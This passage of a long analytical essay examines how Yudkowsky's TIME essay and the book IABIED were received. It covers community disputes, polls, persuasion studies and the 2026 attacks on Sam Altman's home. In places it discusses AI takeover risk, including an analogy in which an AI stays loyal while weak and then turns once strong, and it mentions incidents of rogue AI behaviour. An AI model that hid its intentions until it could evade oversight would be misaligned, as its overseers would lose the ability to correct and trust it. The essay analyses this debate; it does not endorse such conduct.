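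His answer about distraction holds for researchers, since some can study how to inspect chips while others study how to inspect models. It does not cover the donor, who had heard about one proposal and assumed the whole field supported it. A campaign for a ban can crowd out other work this way even if it takes no money or staff from anyone.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Bensinger was putting too much weight on one paragraph. He agreed that MacAskill's words, read literally, implied "a kind of crazy worldview". But he thought MacAskill had meant only that a worldwide ban on AGI development right now, with crude tools such as forbidding anyone to own more than eight GPUs, was very unlikely and might backfire. Habryka guessed that MacAskill supported monitoring of computing power and perhaps pauses under certain conditions. He still shared Bensinger's dislike of the review and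 found its treatment of the book's proposals far too dismissive.

Habryka, an expert reader trying to clear up a misunderstanding, made a mistake of his own when he summarized the book as banning anyone from owning more than eight GPUs. Another reader pointed out that eight is only the number above which international monitors would start to take an interest, and that it refers to the most advanced chips of 2024. The reader expected the mistake to be common, since most people think of the graphics cards in home computers. Someone who had helped write that part of the website admitted that the most powerful desktop cards would probably count as AI chips too. People summarizing the essay in 2023 had made the same kind of mistake when they left out Yudkowsky's conditions for an air strike.

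MacAskill replied and confirmed most of Habryka's guess. He favored monitoring and denied wanting a race. He granted that he had worded his sentence about governance poorly, and had some sympathy with the complaint that his review had a "missing mood", since many readers would not know how worried he was. He was happy to say that the current situation was crazy, and that it would be "extremely valuable to have the option to slow down AI development in the future". Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, had apparently written the sentence about slowing down earlier in the discussion. Bensinger had answered that he would have felt dramatically more positive about MacAskill's review if it had included those words and was otherwise unchanged.

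Bensinger apologised in case he had misunderstood, and added a note at the top of his post saying that he might have. He told Shlegeris that he had been overconfident and had let an older impression of MacAskill's views as oddly optimistic influence his reading. He thought he should have set out the choices MacAskill faced and asked which he accepted, instead of publishing a best guess at his position. But he still found MacAskill "unvirtuously cagey or spin-y" and expected that the review would have misled most readers in the same way. Shlegeris disagreed, and said the AI systems he had asked also found Bensinger's summary unfair.

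The quarrel helps in judging the essay because the positions were reversed. In 2023 Yudkowsky's defenders complained that people read too much into two sentences. This time one of his colleagues read too much into a paragraph posted on X, though its author's other writing was easy to find and nobody pointed to a hostile motive on the colleague's part. If one specialist can misread another this way, ordinary readers of a short piece in TIME had little chance of working out what Yudkowsky left unsaid.

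### Leading with the strongest claim

In his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Shlegeris called the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the risk for a general audience and said he would happily recommend the book to lay readers. He thought the last part, on what to do, was "pretty bad".

Shlegeris made his main objection in an exchange with Bensinger. Yudkowsky and Soares chose to build the book around the claim that superintelligence, on current trends, is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. Shlegeris and MacAskill both reject that claim, and Shlegeris thought the two men had failed to justify it. Yet most decisions depend on much weaker claims, which Bensinger had listed himself: that the companies are reckless, that governments should get involved and monitor computing power, and that the world might at some point want to slow down or stop. Shlegeris thought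 a reviewer could fairly respond to the claim on the cover instead of the ones Yudkowsky and Soares might have emphasised.

Bensinger largely accepted this. He wrote that it would be smart to emphasise the weaker claims much more, and that they mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or something worse. He had made much the same argument when he defended the essay in 2023.

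The weaker claims, however, support only some of what Yudkowsky and Soares want. They are enough to justify tracking chips and preparing a halt that governments could use later, but not an immediate ban lasting decades. MacAskill observed that someone could logically believe both that the risk is 10 percent and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he knew of nobody who did. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore have won more agreement by leading with the weaker claims, though much of it would have been for something short of the ban.

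Yudkowsky and Soares would also have had to play down what they believe. One defender, in *The title is reasonable* (2025), was less sure than they were but thought the book's title was probably true, and was annoyed with people who treated it as a breach of the community's standards. The defender also did not believe that many of the critics really disagreed with the book's core thesis. But MacAskill and Shlegeris, at least, did disagree, and explicitly rejected the part about near certainty.

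### Alexander on the strikes

Alexander wished that Yudkowsky and Soares had said less about strikes in the book, as Mowshowitz had wished about the essay. He complained on Astral Codex Ten that their usual "brutal honesty" and habit of leaning into their own extremism had led them to make the section on strikes against rogue states "unmissable". Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky no more plans to start nuclear wars over data centers than anyone plans to start World War III over Iranian centrifuges.

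Alexander's own readers soon questioned his advice to cite the arms control playbook and move on. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one called arms control a bad analogy because the great powers built their nuclear weapons before they agreed to limit them, whereas under this treaty they would never start. When another commenter asked about enforcement, someone who seems from the wording to be Alexander answered that some "tinpot dictator" would try to get GPUs, and that "we will have the option to bomb him or not bomb him".

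Bombing had come up anyway, as one of Mowshowitz's readers predicted in 2023. Alexander's advice still has some use, because a hostile journalist is more likely to quote a book than an answer in a comment thread, and an author who mentions force only when asked has at least explained the treaty first. But following the advice would delay the argument about strikes more than prevent it.

In the same discussion, someone had predicted that the United States and China would both sign a treaty and then build hidden data centers. The reader who quoted the essay replied that the two countries' secret services would probably find out, and cited the essay's sentence about nuclear risk to show what a country that cheated would risk. The reader understood the sentence as a deterrent, which is how Yudkowsky had explained it two days after the essay appeared.

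Alexander also thought the chapters on enforcement skipped the hard part, getting countries to agree. The chapters reminded him of socialists discussing which jobs they will hold in the commune after the revolution.

Scott Alexander was unsure of his own instincts about publicity. Cautious people in AI safety, himself included, think a moderate message keeps them on good terms with universities, industry and governments. MIRI thinks the public is sick of carefully tested phrases and might rise up against AI if someone spoke clearly. Alexander recalled that about fifteen years earlier, he and others had gently told Yudkowsky that writing Harry Potter fan fiction was a poor use of his time. Hundreds of thousands of people read it, and Alexander still meets students at MIT who privately admit that it brought them into AI safety.

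The story is a fair reason for Alexander to doubt himself, but he remembers it because the gamble succeeded. The fan fiction also recruited talented students one at a time, while the essay and the book ask governments to act. Alexander called the book another "crazy shot in the dark" but thought it had some chance because the American public already dislikes AI. The reasons he listed for that dislike, such as lost jobs, cheating students and bad art, were unrelated to extinction.

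### Collier and Piper

Of the book's critics, Collier was the least persuaded that any publicity helps. In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review for the magazine Asterisk, she noted that Alexander and Mowshowitz were recommending the book to general readers despite their doubts, and answered, "Details matter." She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's "draconian" plan for monitoring chips follows from a very specific scenario in which a single AI suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else. People who expect several competing systems to improve gradually, giving several chances to catch a dangerous one, will want different research and laws. She wrote that mainstream safety organisations think the plan is impossible to carry out and would ruin the world economy if anyone did.

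This makes it harder to divide the book as Shlegeris did, by recommending the explanation and skipping the policy. Collier thought the explanation was flawed too, because Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue for the sudden jump that she thought their certainty depends on. Yudkowsky told her that his case does not need one. Bensinger made the same argument to MacAskill, writing that slower progress was like driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He also compared gradual progress to giving a general one new soldier a day, where the general's loyalty while he is too weak for a coup doesn't show what he will do once he is strong enough. The comparison is a good illustration of why tests on weak systems might mislead, but it does not show that they necessarily will.

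A long-standing reader of Asterisk found Collier's review disappointing and replied to it. *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) also praises Alexander for disagreeing with the book without losing sight of the big picture. One commenter who shared Collier's view conceded that MIRI's case might be plausible without a sudden jump, but saw no argument that made it certain.

Collier said nothing about 2023. She traced Yudkowsky's arguments to 2006 and 2008, which she says he has hardly revised since, and advised newcomers to read his old blog posts instead. She did call the book "marginally less condescending" than the two men's earlier writing. A reviewer for Transformer, in *Book Review* (2025), found the writing "unbearably smug and self-satisfied". The TIME essay's tone also put off at least one reader, a friend of lilly's who called it overwrought without mentioning air strikes. Some of the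 resistance to Yudkowsky is to his manner, and leaving out the strikes would not have removed it.

Piper knows and likes Yudkowsky, and agrees with about half of what he and Soares say. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), in the online magazine The Argument, she compared the split among people who fear AI to the one between centrist and progressive Democrats. The centrists in her comparison think absurd-sounding views cannot win people over and some will turn out to be wrong, so they want to learn more and promise to support regulation if the evidence demands it. In her account, Yudkowsky sees this as a pretence of maturity. He thinks the centrists baffle people by warning that AI might end life on Earth and then asking companies for voluntary audits, and that a demand for a ban would be more popular because it fits the warning.

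Soares had said much the same about SB 1047. Piper cited a Pew survey in which 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. She wrote, "I have no idea who is right in the wars over public opinion," and did not treat the survey as a victory for Yudkowsky. The figures measure concern about AI, not support for a worldwide ban, and they cannot show which message would turn that concern into support.

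She calls herself one of the "unbearable centrists", but her position is close to the demand in TIME. She doubts that the world will give up the promised wealth without proof that superintelligence is possible, near and uncontrollable. Even so, she thinks no democratic society should let companies try to build it. If she were running for president in 2028, her message would be, "No company has the right to hand over humanity's future to AIs." She would have the United States forbid companies to build superintelligence and work with other countries to make sure nobody else did. She does not say what should happen to a country that refuses.

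## What the evidence shows about help and harm

### Polls, 2023 to 2026

Five days after the essay appeared, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. Zvi Mowshowitz cited the combined 46 percent in his April post on the essay and thought people with this worry might want less of whatever caused it.

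The essay may have contributed to that figure, but its effect can't be measured because the series starts after it appeared. YouGov also explained in a follow-up that the extinction question was the last of three. According to Reason, almost 70 percent of respondents in the 3 April poll endorsed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, so respondents had probably read about halting AI just before the extinction question. "Somewhat concerned" is also ambiguous, since it can describe someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely or someone who thinks it is very unlikely but terrible. In the follow-up, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

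Concern fell over the next 20 months. When YouGov repeated the question on 20 November 2023, 43 percent of 1,989 adults were concerned, and in the next wave YouGov (2024) found 39 percent. MarketingProfs reported that the share was 36 percent in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults from the end of 2024. Concern grew again during 2025, according to YouGov.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years and counts how many mention AI, robots or computers unprompted. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that this number has risen in every survey.

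| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | Name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction (Observatory) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | – | 7% |
| April 2023 | 46% | 12% |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| Spring 2024 | 39% | 15% |
| Late 2024 | 36% | – |
| December 2025 | – | 24% |
| 2026 | – | 34% |

The two series moved in opposite directions for a year after the essay. The Observatory's rise from 12 to 15 percent could be chance, given samples of about 300, but the fall in YouGov's figure is too large to be chance. One explanation is that more people had heard of the danger while the shock of spring 2023 wore off. Titotal had feared a similar effect, in which a warning loses its force when nothing terrible follows. YouGov's figure has since recovered, which suggests that the loss was temporary.

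The Observatory guesses that the jump in 2026 came from faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer", its name for that year's run of alarming incidents and the news coverage they drew. It warns that its method is rough and that some respondents don't take the questions seriously.

Other recent polls use different questions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely. Only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues, and about 2 percent did both. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 41 percent were concerned that some technology would end the human race. The share was 46 percent among Democrats and 37 percent among Republicans.

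Americans also have other reasons to be unhappy with AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71 percent expected it to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71 percent thought development was going too quickly, with worries about the economy and fairness prominent among the reasons. Someone who wants AI to slow down to protect their job has not necessarily been influenced by Yudkowsky.

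Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* says that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare. Even a perfect series could not isolate the essay's effect, because GPT-4, the six-month letter and the essay all appeared within about two weeks. Polls would reflect their combined effect, plus that of everything people had read about ChatGPT since November. Reason's writer connected the spring polls with the letter.

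The essay could also have persuaded or put off many readers without any trace in the polls, because TIME's readership was small relative to the adult population. The magazine had about 1.6 million print readers, or roughly 0.6 percent of American adults. If every one of them had gone from unconcerned to very concerned, the national figure would have risen by less than a percentage point. To raise it by 3 points, the essay would have had to change the minds of nearly 8 million people, most of whom would have had to come across it online or in someone else's summary.

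### Fifty people who read the essay

The Existential Risk Observatory came closest to testing the essay directly. In April 2023 it recruited 350 Americans through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research, and gave each group of 50 one article or video. One group read Yudkowsky's essay. Another read a TIME article by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory. The other five groups got Stuart Russell on CNN, the psychologist Gary Marcus on CNBC, an item from The Economist, a Fox News article, or a Fox News video.

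Before and after, everyone listed likely causes of extinction, estimated the probability of extinction, and rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10. In a companion study, the Existential Risk Observatory asked 300 people to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a six-month pause.

| Item | People whose awareness rose | Mean change in extinction estimate | Mean change in concern | Mean change in likelihood of voting |
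|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay | 48% | +11 points | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| Russell, CNN | 48% | +9 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Marcus, CNBC | 48% | +9 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| The Economist | 52% | about +8 | +1.5 | – |
| Barten and Yampolskiy, TIME | – | about +4 | +1.3 | – |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about +8 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about +4 | +0.9 | +0.1 |

These readers were given the whole essay, including the sentences on air strikes and nuclear risk, and on average they came away more worried. Some critics had expected the essay to put ordinary readers off. If it did put many off, the others must have become worried enough to raise the average anyway.

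The ranking of the articles means much less. With 50 people in a group, The Economist's lead in awareness amounts to two readers, and a handful of people whose estimates rise from 5 to 90 percent can produce most of an 11-point change in the mean. The comparison between the two TIME articles is the most interesting because the magazine is the same. Yudkowsky's readers raised their estimates by about 7 points more than Barten and Yampolskiy's did, but concern rose by 1.3 points in both groups. The article by the Observatory's own director ranked near the bottom, which suggests that the Observatory did not tilt the test in that article's favour.

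The lack of a control group that read something unrelated is a worse problem than the size of the groups. People who have just read an article about AI killing everyone can guess what the researchers hope to hear when asked the same questions again, which may have inflated every row of the table. The Observatory also questioned people immediately after they read the piece, and acknowledged that it knew nothing about longer effects. Its staff attributed the differences to trust, since more than 80 percent of the people who saw items from TIME, CNN, CNBC and The Economist had some trust in the outlet, compared with 55 to 62 percent for Fox News. Some of Yudkowsky's persuasiveness may therefore have come from readers' trust in TIME.

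The referendum question measured whether people would vote, not how, so someone moved to vote against a pause would also have scored higher. The share who said laboratories should stop rose from 24 to 39 percent on average across the six groups. The groups that watched Russell and Marcus both ended at 54 percent, so the other four, including Yudkowsky's readers, must have averaged about 32. This gap is not very surprising, because Russell and Marcus were arguing for a pause and Yudkowsky had told his readers that a six-month pause was too little. The study did not measure opinions of an indefinite ban or an air strike.

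The study gives the defenders limited support. Like lilly's four friends, these fifty readers became more worried. But the Observatory did not ask whether they thought less of Yudkowsky or others who warn about AI, and critics feared that loss of reputation more than any other harm.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Emily Bender and other critics of the six-month letter feared instead that people who worry about extinction would stop caring about the harm AI already does. The evidence on this question is much better. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about extinction, present harms such as bias, or the benefits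 of AI, while a control group saw none.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was borderline significant after correcting for multiple tests. The difference disappeared in the larger third study. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

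The finding applies only partly to the essay. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. This makes for a clean experiment, but it removes what people argued about in Yudkowsky's case, which was his tone, certainty and demands.

Hoes and Gilardi's result also concerns individuals. A legislature with limited time or a foundation with limited money can neglect one problem for another even if no citizen's worries change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this reservation and sets the result against work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think that influential agendas make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also examines the institutional version of the argument and finds it largely unsupported, since attention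 to present harms has held steady or grown alongside the talk of extinction.

### Which warnings make people act

A message that raises concern about AI doesn't necessarily get people to write to their representative. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw every message about three times.

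Of the six themes, jobs and children did best overall and existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and his colleagues concluded that campaigners should build support for AI regulation on everyday worries. They noted that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low despite the six-month letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when the press covered suicides connected with chatbots.

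This result goes against the advice of Nate Soares and the view of the PauseAI organiser who came to think that extinction should come first. But the method only ranks messages against each other, so a theme that comes last may still move people a little, and the result does not show that talk of extinction puts anybody off. It also reflects what people think would move them, which they may misjudge.

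Trippenbach and his colleagues theorized that a message as stark as the book's title triggers the defenses people put up when reminded of death, so it gets attention but most of the public then dismisses it. They did not test the title. They also had to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film, succeeded in raising concern about nuclear war, which could also kill everyone. They answered that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities, whereas nobody has experienced a hostile superintelligence. That is plausible, and it would mean that the public's response to extinction warnings could change once people have seen AI systems do alarming things.

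Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about the book in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and the rest did not change it.

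The effect depended on what people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average gain of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support any explanation. Even so, the essay and the book also persuaded newcomers more easily than specialists such as William MacAskill.

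The speaker was one of the investigators, and the study had no control group. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and arrived with a median estimate of around 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. TIME readers in 2023 had no moderator to raise objections and were usually less interested in the subject. The study is better evidence for a patient explanation in person than for a short magazine piece.

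Neither study separates the danger from the confidence with which the speaker describes it, and people who shared Yudkowsky's fear objected most often to his confidence. A fair test would give half the readers his text and the other half the same text from an author who puts the risk at 20 percent. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) uses a similar design with chatbot answers. Participants in a fact-checking task see answers in hedged, neutral or confident wording, with phrases ranging from "It is not clear" to "Undoubtedly". But its results would be a poor guide to the essay, because checking a factual claim with a chatbot is very different from deciding whether a stranger is right about the end of the world.

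### Radical flanks in other movements

Defenders of the essay hoped that an extreme demand would make milder ones look reasonable. In 2022 the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg tested this idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. Those who read about both supported the moderate group more, because it seemed less extreme by comparison.

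This is weaker support for Yudkowsky's defenders than it first appears, because the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and a radical agenda alone did not produce it. Yudkowsky's agenda was extremely radical, but his tactic was to write for TIME. The people in AI who used radical tactics were those who attacked Sam Altman's home in 2026, and nobody on either side of the argument over the essay wants to claim that they helped.

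The participants also knew that there were two groups. The contrast can't help moderates with an audience that takes the radicals for the whole movement, as MacAskill thought his potential donor had done.

In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz defends as reasonable a division of labour in which some people ask for what they believe necessary and others for what they believe achievable. He says this approach has often worked, for good in the abolition of slavery and for ill in communism and fascism. These are all cases in which the radicals won, and a fair count would also include the largely forgotten movements that asked for something outrageous and got nothing. Mowshowitz accepts that opponents will attribute the most extreme view available to everyone, but answers that they can always find a target or make one up.

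### Who bought the book, and what outsiders thought

Early sales of the book were good. Mowshowitz reported that it reached number 8 in nonfiction on Apple Books and number 2 in the United Kingdom, with average ratings of 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads. Chart positions measure how a book sells relative to others that week, not how many people finished it or agreed with it. The ratings come from people who chose to read the book and then to rate it. Mowshowitz also relayed David Karsten's remark that most conversations about the book would be with people who had not read it, which was also true of the essay.

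Gary Marcus, whose CNBC interview had been part of the Observatory's test, called the book deeply flawed in his review. But he agreed that a rogue AI is a real possibility, that nobody has solved alignment and that governments should worry more. He rejected the claims that any AI smarter than people would inevitably seek to eliminate them and that people could do nothing to stop it. Buck Shlegeris had similarly recommended taking the weaker claims from Yudkowsky and Soares and leaving the strongest.

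A more distant reader, with a background in social science and national security, wrote *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* for LessWrong. The reviewer had thought extinction by AI exotic and suspected that executives talked about it to promote their products. The book moved the reviewer to being "really just not sure", partly because Yudkowsky and Soares seemed sincere and wanted something that would cost technology companies money. This reaction fits Raemon's 2023 prediction that a demand for a complete shutdown would be hard to mistake for marketing.

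The same reviewer was unimpressed by the proposed treaty, and compared asking for one after such an argument to warning that a war between drug cartels is about to start on your street and then asking you to support a stern resolution from the homeowners' association. The reviewer was surprised that the book did not mention the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal to put atomic energy under a United Nations commission, which resembled what Yudkowsky and Soares want and had better prospects. They found the demands unconvincing but trusted the warning more because of them, whereas critics of the essay had expected its demands to make the danger harder to believe. This evidence comes from one person, who already read Scott Alexander's blog.

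### The predictions of 2023

The essay generally did not cost the cause its credibility or close doors to everyone in it, though critics in 2023 expected it to. *Statement on AI Risk* came out two months after the essay, and the heads of three laboratories signed it. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 28 countries then signed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of frontier AI, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. In March 2026 Harvard's Division of Science co-hosted the talk by Soares, the president of MIRI. Any damage the essay did was not enough to prevent these events.

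The essay can't be credited with it either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* goes straight from the six-month letter to the Center's statement, and attributes the growing room for cooperation to expert statements, government action and public opinion. It also warns that concern does not necessarily lead to policy.

Defenders expected the Overton window to widen, and it did. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the building of AI data centers, and by June the Maine legislature had passed a bill to stop the building of large ones. Citing a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, the radio station 600 WREC (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* that Republicans, who used to be more sceptical of government intervention, were joining a consensus for stronger rules.

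The federal bill to halt data centers resembles the essay's proposal, and Yudkowsky may have helped make it thinkable, but its sponsors have different reasons. According to the Turkish news site Harici, the bill would lift the halt once lawmakers had required government reviews of AI products, prevented mass job losses and limited rises in electricity prices. Communities that oppose data centers mostly object to the power they use and the effect on electricity bills. Yudkowsky wanted the clusters shut down because of the AI they might produce.

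Calls from inside the industry to slow down are closer to Yudkowsky's argument. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slower pace. Abrams (2026) noted in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that Anthropic had already called for slowing AI development globally to avoid "humans losing control over AI systems". President Trump refused to put "brakes" on the industry.

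A company that asks everyone to slow down together is behaving more or less as Yudkowsky described, so his account of the industry looks better now than it did when TeddyW objected to it in 2023. But this doesn't show that his essay led to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Amodei had signed the Center's statement in May 2023, and AI systems became far more capable in the three years between the essay and his call, which gave the laboratories their own reasons to want a slowdown.

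Trump's refusal is equally poor evidence for the critics. Politicians around him were already describing AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China, and a president who believed that would have had reason to refuse even if the TIME essay had never been published.

Duncan (2026) connects the alarm of September 2026 directly with Yudkowsky. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a hostile history of the community around him, Duncan argues that the community's past matters because its alumni are now asking the public to trust them on AI. If so, Yudkowsky's influence came mainly through two decades of writing and the people it drew in, and the essay is a small part of that influence. But Duncan gives most of the credit for the public's recent worry to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of helping to build large models there and at OpenAI.

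The essay's documented influence is narrower. Peter Doocy quoted it in the White House briefing room, Andreessen linked to it, and some people in AI policy reportedly became afraid to mention force because of it. These effects happened within about two years, and the last two support the critics' case. That may be partly because people who attack the essay name it, while people it persuaded may go on to read other things and never mention it again.

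### Violence against AI companies

The most serious charge against the essay concerns violence. In 2023 Mike Solana said that people in AI safety were going to get somebody killed. Early on 10 April 2026, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and then went to the company's headquarters. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, with attempted murder. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he had a document about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", and security staff said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Fortune (2026) reported that somebody fired a gun outside the house two days after the first attack. Nobody was hurt either time.

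Supporters of the industry blamed the people who warn about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted someone at the White House who thought "the doomers" needed to look at "what they have helped incite". The most explicit link to Yudkowsky came from a partisan publication. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* named both the book and the TIME essay, and asked how people who believe the threat is existential can stop at op-eds and speeches. This repeats Solana's second accusation from three years earlier and has the same weakness, since Yudkowsky thinks individual violence is wrong.

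The suspect does have a link to Yudkowsky's ideas, however. People who went through Moreno-Gama's posts described him as a reader of Yudkowsky, though the FBI said in April that it still had work to do on the posts under his name. He had been a member of PauseAI's public chat server, and before the attack he told the makers of a podcast that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". The warnings probably had something to do with what he believed. PauseAI and another protest group, Stop AI, condemned the attack.

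None of this connects him with the essay specifically. He could have found the prediction of extinction in the book, on the PauseAI server, or in the Center's statement, which Altman had signed. The essay's distinctive demand was that governments be ready to use force, and someone who accepted that argument would appeal to lawmakers. In the poll Jain reported, more than a quarter of registered voters, or tens of millions of people, thought extinction by AI likely. Nearly all of them have harmed no one. Still, a belief does harm if it leads even one reader in many millions to violence.

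Others explained the attack in different ways. Altman at first called a critical profile of him "incendiary" and linked it to the attack, according to The Decoder. That week, police in Indianapolis were investigating a shooting over a different grievance. Somebody had fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, a city councilman who had backed a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, discusses the two cases together as part of a wider hostility to technology on the far right and the far left. The Week's *AI* collected commentary that blamed lost jobs, utility bills and the executives' own predictions.

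The experts interviewed in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) thought that the industry makes people desperate by telling them that AI is inevitable and will upend their lives. Abrams comes closest to supporting the charge against Yudkowsky, because she argues that apocalyptic language may be making violence worse by persuading people that the stakes justify anything. But the speakers she criticizes are Altman, Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and Anthropic. If apocalyptic language does have this effect, Yudkowsky shares the responsibility with some of the people who build the systems he wants to ban, and who have much larger audiences.

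Yudkowsky's sentence about strikes came up once more that spring, when The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With Violence* recalled that some people had argued for bombing data centers. It joked that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had taken the proposal seriously by threatening OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi with "complete and utter annihilation". Iran had a quarrel with the United States and an American data center within range, so it did not need Yudkowsky's reasons for destroying the site.
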